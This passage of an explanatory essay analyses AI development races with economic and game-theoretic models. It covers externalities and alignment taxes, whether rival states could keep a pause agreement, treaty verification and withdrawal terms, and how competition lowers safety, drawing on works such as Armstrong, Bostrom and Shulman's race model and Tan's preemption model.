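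The firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm that lowers its costs takes business from its competitors, which benefits the firm but not the industry. When one of five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) cuts its costs, its own profit rises 3.7 times as much as the industry's.

The provider may underinvest in training because it spends the money before it bargains over fees, and each firm negotiates only for itself even though the training benefits every firm. Suppose that the firms pay by subscription and do some of the training themselves, that the provider gets half of the surplus in each negotiation, and that $\rho$ is one half. The provider then does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so the models end up equally safe but at a higher total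 cost. If the provider does all the training, its underinvestment can make the models less safe.

The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they can't do so because they negotiate separately. In Tsoy's model, shifting existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider doesn't help, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees. Counting the harm to consumers doesn't always raise the best level of safety either. Safer models are cheaper to use, so firms use them more, which leads to more accidents.

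Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and the formula suggests that the results would not carry over to it. If $b$ is zero, neither the provider nor the firms do any extra safety training. For extinction, $b$ is probably close to zero, because a firm faces no fines or lost bookings beforehand and would have no customers to lose afterwards. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection. In another AI Impacts example, someone can hire an AI lawyer for \$100 or a human one for \$10,000. They believe that relying on such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and they care about that, but one purchase makes so little difference that they are unwilling to pay the extra \$9,900.

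Customers want models that follow instructions reliably and that hackers cannot steal. Both properties might also help prevent a catastrophe, but nobody knows how much. A misaligned system could do well on everything customers check and still cause harm in other situations.

### The value that developers do not capture

Developers don't receive all the benefits of AI either. If a customer pays \$20 for help worth \$200 to them, the developer doesn't receive the other \$180. Competitors also copy successful ideas and drive down prices. For these reasons, economists often conclude that companies innovate too little. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, makes a related argument about AI. It suggests that some market power may be good for the industry because it rewards innovation, and that breaking it up could lead to higher prices and worse products in the long run.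 The article cites the work for which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared a Nobel prize in 2025.

If AI is undersupplied in this way, slowing it down could do more harm than good. The net externality is positive if $B>\Delta p\,L_o$. At \$1 million a life, a 0.1 percent risk of extinction costs the average person \$1,000, so the rest of the world gains if the step is worth more than that to the average person over their lifetime. An AI that cured common diseases would easily be worth more. At a 10 percent risk, the benefit would have to exceed \$100,000, probably by a lot, since people usually demand more than proportional compensation for a large risk of death. Someone who thinks the risk is small and the benefits enormous can therefore accept everything above about externalities and still want AI to go faster.

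But a developer can take too much risk even when its product is good for the world on balance. The two inequalities imply that it will accept more risk than the planner whenever

$$\frac{G}{G+B}>\frac{L_d}{L_d+L_o}$$

that is, whenever its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm. The company in the illustration bears about one eight-thousandth of the harm. If it captures only 1 percent of the benefits, it will accept a risk 80 times as large as the planner would. The argument that innovators capture little of the value they create would have to hold to an extraordinary degree to cancel this out.

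Whether the externality is positive or negative also depends on the decision. Building advanced AI at all may have a positive externality, even though skipping three months of tests has a negative one. Even if each year of delay lowers the chance of survival by half a percentage point, as in Jones's optimistic case, the tests are worth the wait if they reduce the chance of extinction by more than about an eighth of a point. A government could, without contradiction, subsidise AI research and penalise the risks that developers take. It would also have good reason to subsidise safety research, whose benefits are even harder to capture. Leigh likewise thinks the problem is the mix of innovation, not innovation as such.

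### Alignment taxes and wedges

AI safety researchers often discuss these problems in different terms. They use "alignment tax" for the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended. This is comparable to what a factory owner spends on a chimney filter to reduce harm, rather than to a tax collected by a government. Economists use "wedge between private and social return" for the part of the benefit that goes to people other than the one who pays.

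The illustration shows how the two fit together. A safety measure that removes a 0.1 percent risk of extinction is worth \$1 billion to the company and about \$8 trillion to the world. If the alignment tax is \$500 million, the company will pay it without any outside pressure. If it is \$5 billion, the company won't, although the world would gain far more than that. Technical researchers can help by finding a way to do the same thing for less than \$1 billion. Governments can help by giving the company more than \$5 billion of its own at stake. (Tsoy uses "alignment tax" more narrowly, for the loss of usefulness that safety training can cause, and assumes that the extra training in the model causes none. If it did, customers might pay less for a safer product.)

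In a "race to the bottom", competitors keep lowering their safety standards in response to one another. The wedge exists even without rivals, since a monopolist that bore one eight-thousandth of the harm would also take too much risk. Competition does not always lower safety. In Tsoy's model, it pushes firms to spend more on safety that lowers their own costs, although it also reduces the profits they could spend on it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that companies might keep building superintelligence even if everyone involved recognised the danger of extinction and would give up a good deal of wealth to reduce it. This would also require each company to expect that the others would carry on without it or break any agreement to stop.

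## Whether two rivals would keep an agreement to stop

Suppose two rivals, such as the United States and China, promise each other not to build advanced AI. No court can hold them to it, so each will keep its promise only if pausing suits it better than building, which depends partly on what it expects the other to do.

### Two games

Game theorists describe such situations by what each side gets in four cases. Call a side's payoff $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. A side that defects while the other cooperates gets $T$, and the side that cooperated gets $S$. In a prisoner's dilemma,

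$$T>R>P>S$$

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if neither informed than if both did. Since $T>R$ and $P>S$, defecting is always the better reply. An unenforced promise to cooperate would not hold, because each side would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

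In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can go off alone to catch a hare. The order is now

$$R>T\ge P>S$$

Each hunter waits for the stag if they trust the other to do the same, and otherwise goes after hares. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, though both hunters prefer the stag. They can keep an agreement to hunt the stag without enforcement, as long as each is sure enough that the other will keep it.

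### Where the dilemma ends

To see which game describes AI, set the value of both sides pausing at 0. Winning the race with an AI that does what its developers intended is worth $W$, losing to such an AI is worth $L$, and a catastrophe is worth $D$, where $L$ and $D$ are negative. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability $q$. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs are then

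$$R=0,\qquad T=(1-q)W+qD$$

$$P=\tfrac12(1-q)(W+L)+qD,\qquad S=(1-q)L+qD$$

Against a rival that builds, building is always better, because the danger is the same either way and the builder at least has a chance of winning. Against a rival that pauses, building is better only while $T$ is above zero. The dilemma therefore ends, and the stag hunt begins, once

$$q>\frac{W}{W+|D|}$$

The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. A deal needs a probability above 50 percent only if winning is as good as a catastrophe is bad.

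The philosophy teacher whose students ask why anyone is still building advanced AI made this argument in August 2026, and considers a ratio of nine conservative because a catastrophe probably means extinction. Some decision-makers would choose a much lower ratio. A head of state who expects AI to cure ageing in time to save their own life might think a catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, which would put the threshold at 33 percent. Even at a ratio of nine, the survey medians of 5 and 10 percent do not exceed the threshold. The claim that AI is not a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends as much on a value judgement as on the odds.

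The value of losing does not appear in the threshold, but it affects whether the rivals want an agreement at all. If $W=1$, $D=-9$, and losing is only half as bad as winning is good (perhaps because the rival shares most of one's values), both sides prefer racing to pausing when $q$ is below about 2.7 percent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, study an agreement to go slowly instead of one to stop. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. The country that gets there first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If either speeds up, both pay a cost $c$. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival speeds up has a chance $x$ of being first, which is less than one half. Speeding up alone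 therefore raises a country's chance of being first from $0.5$ to $1-x$, and it pays if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c$$

Despite the report's title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the inequality holds. Otherwise it is a coordination game similar to the stag hunt. For example, if $A-B=10$ and $x=0.2$, mutual restraint is stable only if the shared cost exceeds 3.

Fear of losing can create a dilemma in this model because it widens the gap between $A$ and $B$. Somebody still wins when both countries go slowly, so a country can make itself less likely to lose by speeding up. When both stop, there is no defeat to avoid, so in this respect an agreement to stop is easier to keep than an agreement to slow down.

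Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a fixed pace for a series of rounds, with a chance in each round that AGI arrives. Suppose the advantage of speeding up alone exceeds the shared loss by 1. If the chance of AGI is 5 percent a round, restraint is stable if the baseline pace yields at least 0.05 more per round than speeding up alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must yield at least 1 more. Countries may therefore break an agreement as AGI gets closer, even if they kept it easily before.

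### People who race and games that reward racing

Katja Grace has argued against the arms-race picture for years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider preventing it, instead of only trying to build a safe one first. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (TIME, 2023), she pointed out that the winner of this race may be the AI itself, rather than one of the racers as in an ordinary arms race.

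AI companies may act as if they are in a race even if their incentives do not reward racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that a group of people can play chess very hard at a tournament that gives prizes only for checkers. The stag hunt makes her point more exact, because both sides building is an equilibrium in that game too. Seeing two rivals build at full speed is therefore no evidence that they would continue if each expected the other to stop.

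Katzke and Futerman have applied the stag hunt, which political scientists also call a trust dilemma, to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues place them among researchers who looked for conditions under which cooperation would be both desirable and stable, and who recommended compliance checks and penalties for defection. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma that leads the United States and China to sabotage each other, but Root finds that the conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes existential risks that accumulate.

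Other people expect states to break any treaty they sign, and the history in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives them some support. Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Biological Weapons Convention had been violated, and by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted climate plans due that February. But North Korea is the only country that has used the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of what a state will do, though the record doesn't show that treaties are worthless.

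### How sure each side has to be

That matters because a stag hunt needs trust. Take $W=1$, $L=-1$, $D=-9$ and $q=0.2$, which is well above the 10 percent threshold. Each side then faces these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −2.6 |
| Build | −1.0 | −1.8 |

If a side thinks that its rival will pause with probability $b$, pausing is its best reply when

$$-2.6(1-b)>-1.0b-1.8(1-b)$$

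which gives $b>0.44$. A government that thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to pause should build, although it would be better off if both paused and although building carries a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

For other values of $q$, the required confidence is $(1-q)/9q$, which is 81 percent when the danger is 12 percent and 26 percent when it is 30 percent. Just past the threshold, a pause is stable but requires almost complete trust, so crossing the threshold changes little at first. How bad losing would be now matters as well. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence at $q=0.2$ would rise from 44 to 71 percent. People who stress how terrible it would be to lose to China are right that this makes pausing riskier, though it does not turn a stag hunt into a dilemma.

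Verification can make a government confident enough in its rival to pause. Suppose a government gives its rival a 30 percent chance of pausing. Its expected payoff is −1.82 if it pauses and −1.56 if it builds, so building is better. If inspections raise that chance to 80 percent, the expected payoff is −0.52 for pausing and −1.16 for building. Pausing is now better, even though the technology is the same and neither side has threatened the other.

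Verification can also help in a real dilemma if the other side responds to cheating. At $q=0.05$, secretly building alone is worth 0.5, so a state would cheat even on a partner it trusted. If the partner catches it early and resumes building, the cheating state ends up in an even race worth −0.45. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of early detection exceeds about 53 percent.

### When the rivals see the danger differently

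So far, both governments have agreed on $q$. Suppose instead that one puts it at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent. The less worried government prefers to build regardless of what its rival does. The more worried one can see this, so it builds too, because its payoff is −1.8 if it builds and −2.6 if it alone stops. The lower estimate therefore determines the outcome, and convincing only one government of the danger is not enough. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that cooperation depends on a shared assessment of the risk.

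A payment from the more worried government could persuade the less worried one to pause. The less worried government estimates that it would gain 0.5 from building alone, so it would pause for any larger sum. The more worried government would give up as much as 1.8 to avoid the race, but if it had to pay more than 1.0, it would prefer to stop paying and build alone. A payment between 0.5 and 1.0 gives both a reason to keep the deal, if they can transfer benefits that easily and the payments stop when either government cheats.

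Rivals may also agree that the danger is serious while each believes it is the more careful one. In her essay for TIME, Grace imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might otherwise sprint and would be clumsier. If each side puts its own risk of causing a catastrophe at 20 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, the confidence needed for a pause rises from 44 to 62 percent. At least one side must be wrong about who is more careful, but whether an agreement holds depends on what they believe.

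The danger may also be greater when both sides build, either because they rush each other or because the loser's AI could still cause a catastrophe. This added danger doesn't always make a mutual pause easier to keep. If one builder creates a 20 percent risk and two create a 30 percent risk, each side does better to pause even if its rival builds, so both would stop without any agreement. But if one builder creates a 5 percent risk and two create a 20 percent risk, each side wants to build if the other pauses and to pause if the other builds. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the stable outcomes, one side builds and the other pauses, so each side will try to convince the other that it won't give way.

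### What a cheat can gain

If a state breaks an agreement, its rivals may notice and respond, so it is not certain to win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes this possibility in a model of agreements that rely on special AI chips. Each chip would contain a separate processor that can prove to outsiders how the chip has been used, or block forbidden uses.

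They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and both catastrophe and defeat a value of 0. Winning is worth $u$. If a violation starts a race with a probability $q$ of catastrophe, and the violator would otherwise win with probability $w$, the agreement is stable when

$$u(1-q)w<1$$

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The agreement holds as long as the violator's chance of winning is below 74 percent. They think fast detection could keep that chance below the limit, since a rival that responds at once would have a nearly even chance of winning. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, and the agreement holds only if the violator's head start is small.

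The inequality also shows when detection doesn't matter. Even a rival who is sure to win the race by violating the agreement, if there is no catastrophe, will keep the agreement if $q$ is above $1-1/u$. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as $1/u$, which does not follow from their own condition. For $u=5$, theSprinted threshold is 20 percent and the correct one is 80 percent. The corrected threshold is the same as $W/(W+|D|)$ in the simpler model, written on a different scale.

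Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since states would probably rather lose to other people than have AI destroy them. That preference makes cheating more attractive. In their example, if defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on the violator's chance of winning would fall from 74 to 61 percent. They add that a violator with a long lead could use some of it to reduce the danger by working more carefully. A high risk in an all-out race may therefore fail to deter a state that expects to be far ahead.

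The design of the chips affects a state's chance of winning by breaking the agreement. Chips that only report how they are used leave every state free to respond to a violation, which keeps the race close. But they also leave large amounts of computing power ready for a sudden race if the agreement collapses. With chips that block forbidden uses, a state that found a way around the block could run ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think states might be less willing to join an agreement that relies on blocking chips.

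### What inspectors would look for

The most detailed proposal so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would require approval and monitoring. Outside a monitored facility, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about \$500,000 in 2025.

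The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. If there is credible information about a suspicious site, the council can order an inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Such inspections would give each side the confidence it needs to cooperate in a stag hunt. But the council acts by consensus and at first has only two members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would itself be suspicious, and the draft lets both countries rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the parties must offer asylum. Still, each side would have to judge its rival without the best evidence when it had most reason to worry.

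Chip inspections would also become less informative over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years 16 chips could do the work that once took 432. The draft therefore restricts research too, but small teams with ordinary computers are much harder to detect than data centres. A government that began with good reason to trust its rival could have less reason each year, even if the rival never cheated.

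### Leaving the agreement

A state can also leave openly. Under the draft treaty, it must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, which would remove most of what it could gain by leaving. But a state that intended to race would have little reason to comply, and the draft ultimately relies on sanctions, sabotage or military force. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

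Finke recommends only four months' notice for leaving the agreement, because a country outside it might acquire enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. But short notice also gives the remaining members less time to respond if one member leaves to start a race. Twelve months is better if most of the danger comes from the members, and four if it comes from outsiders whom the members cannot watch or stop.

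States also need to know how the agreement would end if it succeeded. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the main nuclear arms treaties and the Paris Agreement, defines when its goal has been met. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to race. A condition based on progress in safety would follow the danger more closely, but governments might disagree about whether it had been met. Finke proposes a five-year term in which a new organisation works out the conditions, with a possible two-year extension if the members cannot agree on them.

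An agreement to pause is easier to keep if both sides expect it to end well. The simplest model gives a mutual pause a value of 0. If both sides instead expect it to lead eventually to safer AI worth 0.3 to each, the risk at which the dilemma ends falls from 10 to 7 percent. A side that expects the pause to be permanent lacks this incentive to keep it, and has more reason to cheat if it values AI highly.

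### Paying states to join

The country in the lead has the most to lose by stopping. At the values in Aarne and Petrie's main example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse the agreement, because the race is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement only 1, although they suggest that such a leader might still join. They propose that the country that is behind offer concessions. It could give up part of its benefit from the agreement and still do better than in the race, which is worth only 0.27 to it. If the two could divide the benefits of cooperation freely, the leader would need slightly more than 1.08 of the total of 2, leaving about 0.92 for the other country. The concessions could be better trade terms or a larger allowance of computing power for the leader.

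Two countries cannot stop AI development by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They propose offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that did not join the agreement would be cut off from advanced chips and might face sanctions.

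For most countries, access to existing AI would probably be worth more than a small chance of winning a race. Access would be less persuasive to a government that has a serious AI programme of its own and thinks the danger is exaggerated. Rewarding such a government for stopping also gives others a reason to start programmes that they can later agree to stop. An agreement avoids some of this problem if every member receives the benefits and loses them by cheating, because a country then cannot get more of them by first making itself a threat.

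## How a race to be first lowers safety

In the games so far, each side either builds or pauses, and the builder has no control over how dangerous its system is. Real developers also decide how long to test a system and how many of its faults to fix. If testing and fixing take time, a developer that fears losing has a reason to do less of both, so the race itself adds to the danger.

### Safety as a handicap

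*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a simple contest between several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which covers its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c-s$, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect the probability of disaster.

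A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e=0$ the teams don't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high even between teams that like each other, if losing would be very bad for them.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one leads by $d$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below $s-d$, which is then its own chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it can expect $(1-e)s$. It will overtake if

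$$s-d>(1-e)s,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad s>\frac{d}{e}$$

The leader therefore cannot set its safety above $d/e$ without losing the race. With a lead $d$ of 0.2 and an enmity $e$ of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower can draw level by setting its safety at 0.2, and the resulting 20 percent chance of success is worth exactly as much to it as letting the leader win. In equilibrium the follower chooses this level, so the leader would lose if it became any more careful.

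A lead of 0.5 would allow the leader to take every precaution. Lower enmity also raises safety. At $e=0.25$, the original lead of 0.2 is enough for a safety level of 0.8. But if the teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain, even though each would have been better off letting the other win safely.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. The table gives the average chance of disaster that their formulas imply at $\mu=2$.

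| What each team knows | 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 5 teams, $e=0.5$ | 2 teams, $e=1$ | 5 teams, $e=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that then cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by only $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $es$ to it. But the cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at $s=\mu/(en)$, so with two teams at $\mu=2$ both choose complete safety. Once everyone knows everyone's capability, two closely matched teams can see that a tiny cut in safety would decide the race, and their safety collapses.

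If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. When capability matters little and enmity is low, this can make disaster more likely than if the teams knew everyone's capabilities. With two teams and both the importance of capability ($\mu$) and enmity ($e$) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent when teams know only their own capabilities and 67 percent when they know everyone's.

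In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. Companies now publish test results for each new model, so they know much more about how they compare with their rivals.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. It narrows the expected gap between the best team and the next, and a team that is less likely to win loses less by being careless. But more teams can lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

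### Races that luck can decide

It is hard to believe that two equal teams would accept certain disaster. They do so in the model because the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If two states have performance levels $k_i$ and $k_j$ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

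$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m(k_i-k_j)\right)}$$

The parameter $m$ is called the decisiveness of the race. A team with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at $m=1$ and 88 percent of the time at $m=10$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners when luck matters more. Luck also changes how information affects safety. In the main simulation, where enmity is 0.9, states that know each other's capabilities are safer than states that know only their own as long as $m$ is below about 6. A state that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble, and two states that learn they are close no longer expect a small cut in safety to decide the race. Above 6, states that learn they are close behave much as Armstrong and colleagues feared, and secrecy is safer.

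A race may become more decisive as the technology matures, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the United States was spending heavily. It later ran the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

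The missile race is a less convincing example. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, when the United States had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so the mistaken belief cannot explain most of the build-up.

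Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser can cause a disaster, for instance by testing a dangerous system before its rival wins. Each state then takes less care, because part of the benefit of its care goes to its rival. In one case, neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Both states then choose 55 percent of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, as long as that level was itself below complete safety.

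### Laggards and safer technology

A state that is behind may still keep racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that can last for many rounds. Two states learn about a technology in three steps, at a pace that depends partly on chance. In each round, they can wait or deploy a version of it. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least, so it carries the highest risk. A state that reaches the third step has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

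A lagging state that deploys its only version of the technology is working at the limit of its knowledge. In one example, each attempt carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, whereas a state one step ahead could deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1 percent. If the lagging state would deploy anyway, everyone is safer once it has caught up. But it deploys early only if losing would be very bad and its cruder technology has a reasonable chance of winning. Otherwise it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous because both states then deploy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who fell behind in a simplified two-player race also took more risks.

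Stafford and colleagues find that making the technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In another of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead. If deploying at full power carries a 21 percent risk of disaster per attempt, the states can keep to an equilibrium in which both wait, and deploy only a weaker version if the laggard catches up. The overall chance of disaster is then about 4 percent. If researchers reduce the risk at full power to 16 percent, both states deploy at full power at once, and the overall chance rises to about 17 percent. Even if the research reduced the risk to 6 percent per attempt, the overall chance would be higher than before.

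This is like a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster. The effect does the most harm where states were holding back. If enmity is so high that they would deploy at full power anyway, safer technology makes them safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a small advance in safety until they have a larger one, or work on making a weaker version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead. Both require knowing roughly where the tipping point is. The values chosen for the example put it between 16 and 21 percent, but nobody knows the figure for AI.

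### Deploying before a rival does

Once a developer has finished a system, it must still decide when to release it. David Tan studies this decision in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (circulated December 2025, revised May 2026). He starts from the value of being able to wait. For example, a company with a licence to drill for oil can wait to see what happens to the price, and the more money it would lose on a bad well, the more that option is worth.

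In Tan's model, two rivals can use the time to make AGI safer. After safety research lasting $\tau$ years, the probability that the system is aligned is

$$\pi=1-\exp(-\lambda\tau)$$

where $\lambda$ is the speed of learning. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 a year, the probability is 63 percent after five years and 86 percent after ten. For a developer with no rivals, this would be a strong reason to wait.

The freedom to wait is worth much less if a rival can take the prize in the meantime. Let $V$ be the value of an aligned AGI, $I$ the cost of deploying it and $D$ the loss that each side suffers if it is misaligned. If the winner takes everything, the side that deploys first and the side that comes second can expect

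$$\text{First}=\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad \text{Second}=-(1-\pi)D$$

The side that waited suffers the disaster just the same. Since the expected loss $(1-\pi)D$ appears in both payoffs, it cancels when a side compares them, and going first is better whenever $V>I/\pi$. But going first is profitable in itself only if

$$V>\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Between these two values, each side deploys even though it expects to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

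With $I=1$, $\pi=0.8$ and $D=20$, each side will deploy once AGI is worth more than 1.25, even though deploying is profitable only above 6.25. If AGI is worth 4, the side that goes first expects to lose 1.8 and the other expects to lose 4, so both want to go first. A planner who counted both sides' losses would wait until AGI was worth 11.25.

If $D$ doubles to 40, the rivals still deploy at 1.25, but the break-even value rises from 6.25 to 11.25. A larger disaster therefore widens the region where deploying is a mistake, without changing how the rivals behave.

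This result depends on leaving out a third possibility, that neither side deploys and both get 0. At $V=4$, a side that was sure its rival would wait would wait too, since 0 is better than −1.8. Tan justifies the omission by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if it gets the chance. But if the rival would deploy only with probability $p$, the average payoff from waiting is $-4p$, and a side should wait whenever $p$ is below 45 percent. When $D$ is 40, that threshold rises to 72.5 percent. So a larger disaster encourages restraint if the rival's behaviour is uncertain, which is one reason models disagree about the effect of greater danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, in which case a side that races is partly causing the threat it is trying to escape.

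The loss also stops cancelling if each side believes it is the more careful one, like the sprinter on thin ice in Grace's essay. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70. The expected loss from coming second is now 6 instead of 4. The extra 2 is more than the cost of deploying, so the developer would rather deploy an AGI with no value than leave it to the rival. This motive grows with $D$, so people who are terrified of a catastrophe can be in the greatest hurry if they trust their rivals even less than themselves.

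### Whether a smaller accident would help

Tan doubts that a limited disaster, such as an AI system crashing the financial markets or cutting off power to hospitals, would frighten developers into cooperating, as some people hope. Such an accident might persuade everyone that $D$ is larger than they thought, but $D$ cancels, so neither side would change its plans. Developers who think they are safer than their rivals would go even faster. He makes an exception for an accident severe enough to bring about new rules on liability or on sharing the prize.

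The model supports this conclusion less strongly than Tan suggests. An accident would probably also lower developers' estimates of $\pi$, which doesn't cancel. If their estimate fell from 80 to 40 percent, the value at which they deploy would double from 1.25 to 2.5, so they would hold back some systems. But the break-even value would rise much further, to 32.5, so the range of harmful deployments would still grow. The company responsible might also lose customers or face lawsuits, and private losses of that kind do deter deployment in Tan's model. If the accident also led each side to expect more caution from the other, the case for going first would weaken.

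### Penalties and shared prizes

Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. One imposes a loss only on the side that deploys. Developers would have to put up money, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. They would put up the money in advance because a penalty due only after a catastrophe could not be collected if nobody survived.

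Tan calculates that the penalty must be $2D$, the combined loss of both sides, to make the rivals wait as long as the planner would. In the example, $2D$ is 40. His formula applies the penalty only when the system turns out to be misaligned, which happens one time in five. But under the rule he describes, developers forfeit the money for any uncertified deployment, so a penalty of 8 has the same effect.

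Either sum would be impossibly large if $D$ stood for human extinction. Tan accepts this and thinks the mechanism would work best for disasters that people survive, though even a smaller penalty would make developers wait somewhat longer. The two rivals in his model are also sovereign states, and it is unclear who could force them to deposit the money, or who could withhold it afterwards.

The other remedy is to give the runner-up a share $S$ of the prize. The value at which the rivals deploy then becomes

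$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

In the example, a share of 30 percent raises this value from 1.25 to about 3.1, and a share of 44 percent raises it to the planner's 11.25. If the two sides split the prize equally, neither gains by being first.

Prize-sharing works in the older model as well. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge by every competitor to give away a fraction $\tau$ of the profits if it wins. The money goes to good causes, and $e_w$ measures how much a competitor dislikes seeing it go there, on the same scale as enmity. For the purpose of choosing safety, enmity falls from $e$ to

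$$e\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_w}$$

Suppose both teams in the race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well ($e_w=0.2$). Effective enmity falls to 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 even though it gives away half its profits, and the loser's rises from 0.20 to 0.47, so both teams should want to make the pledge.

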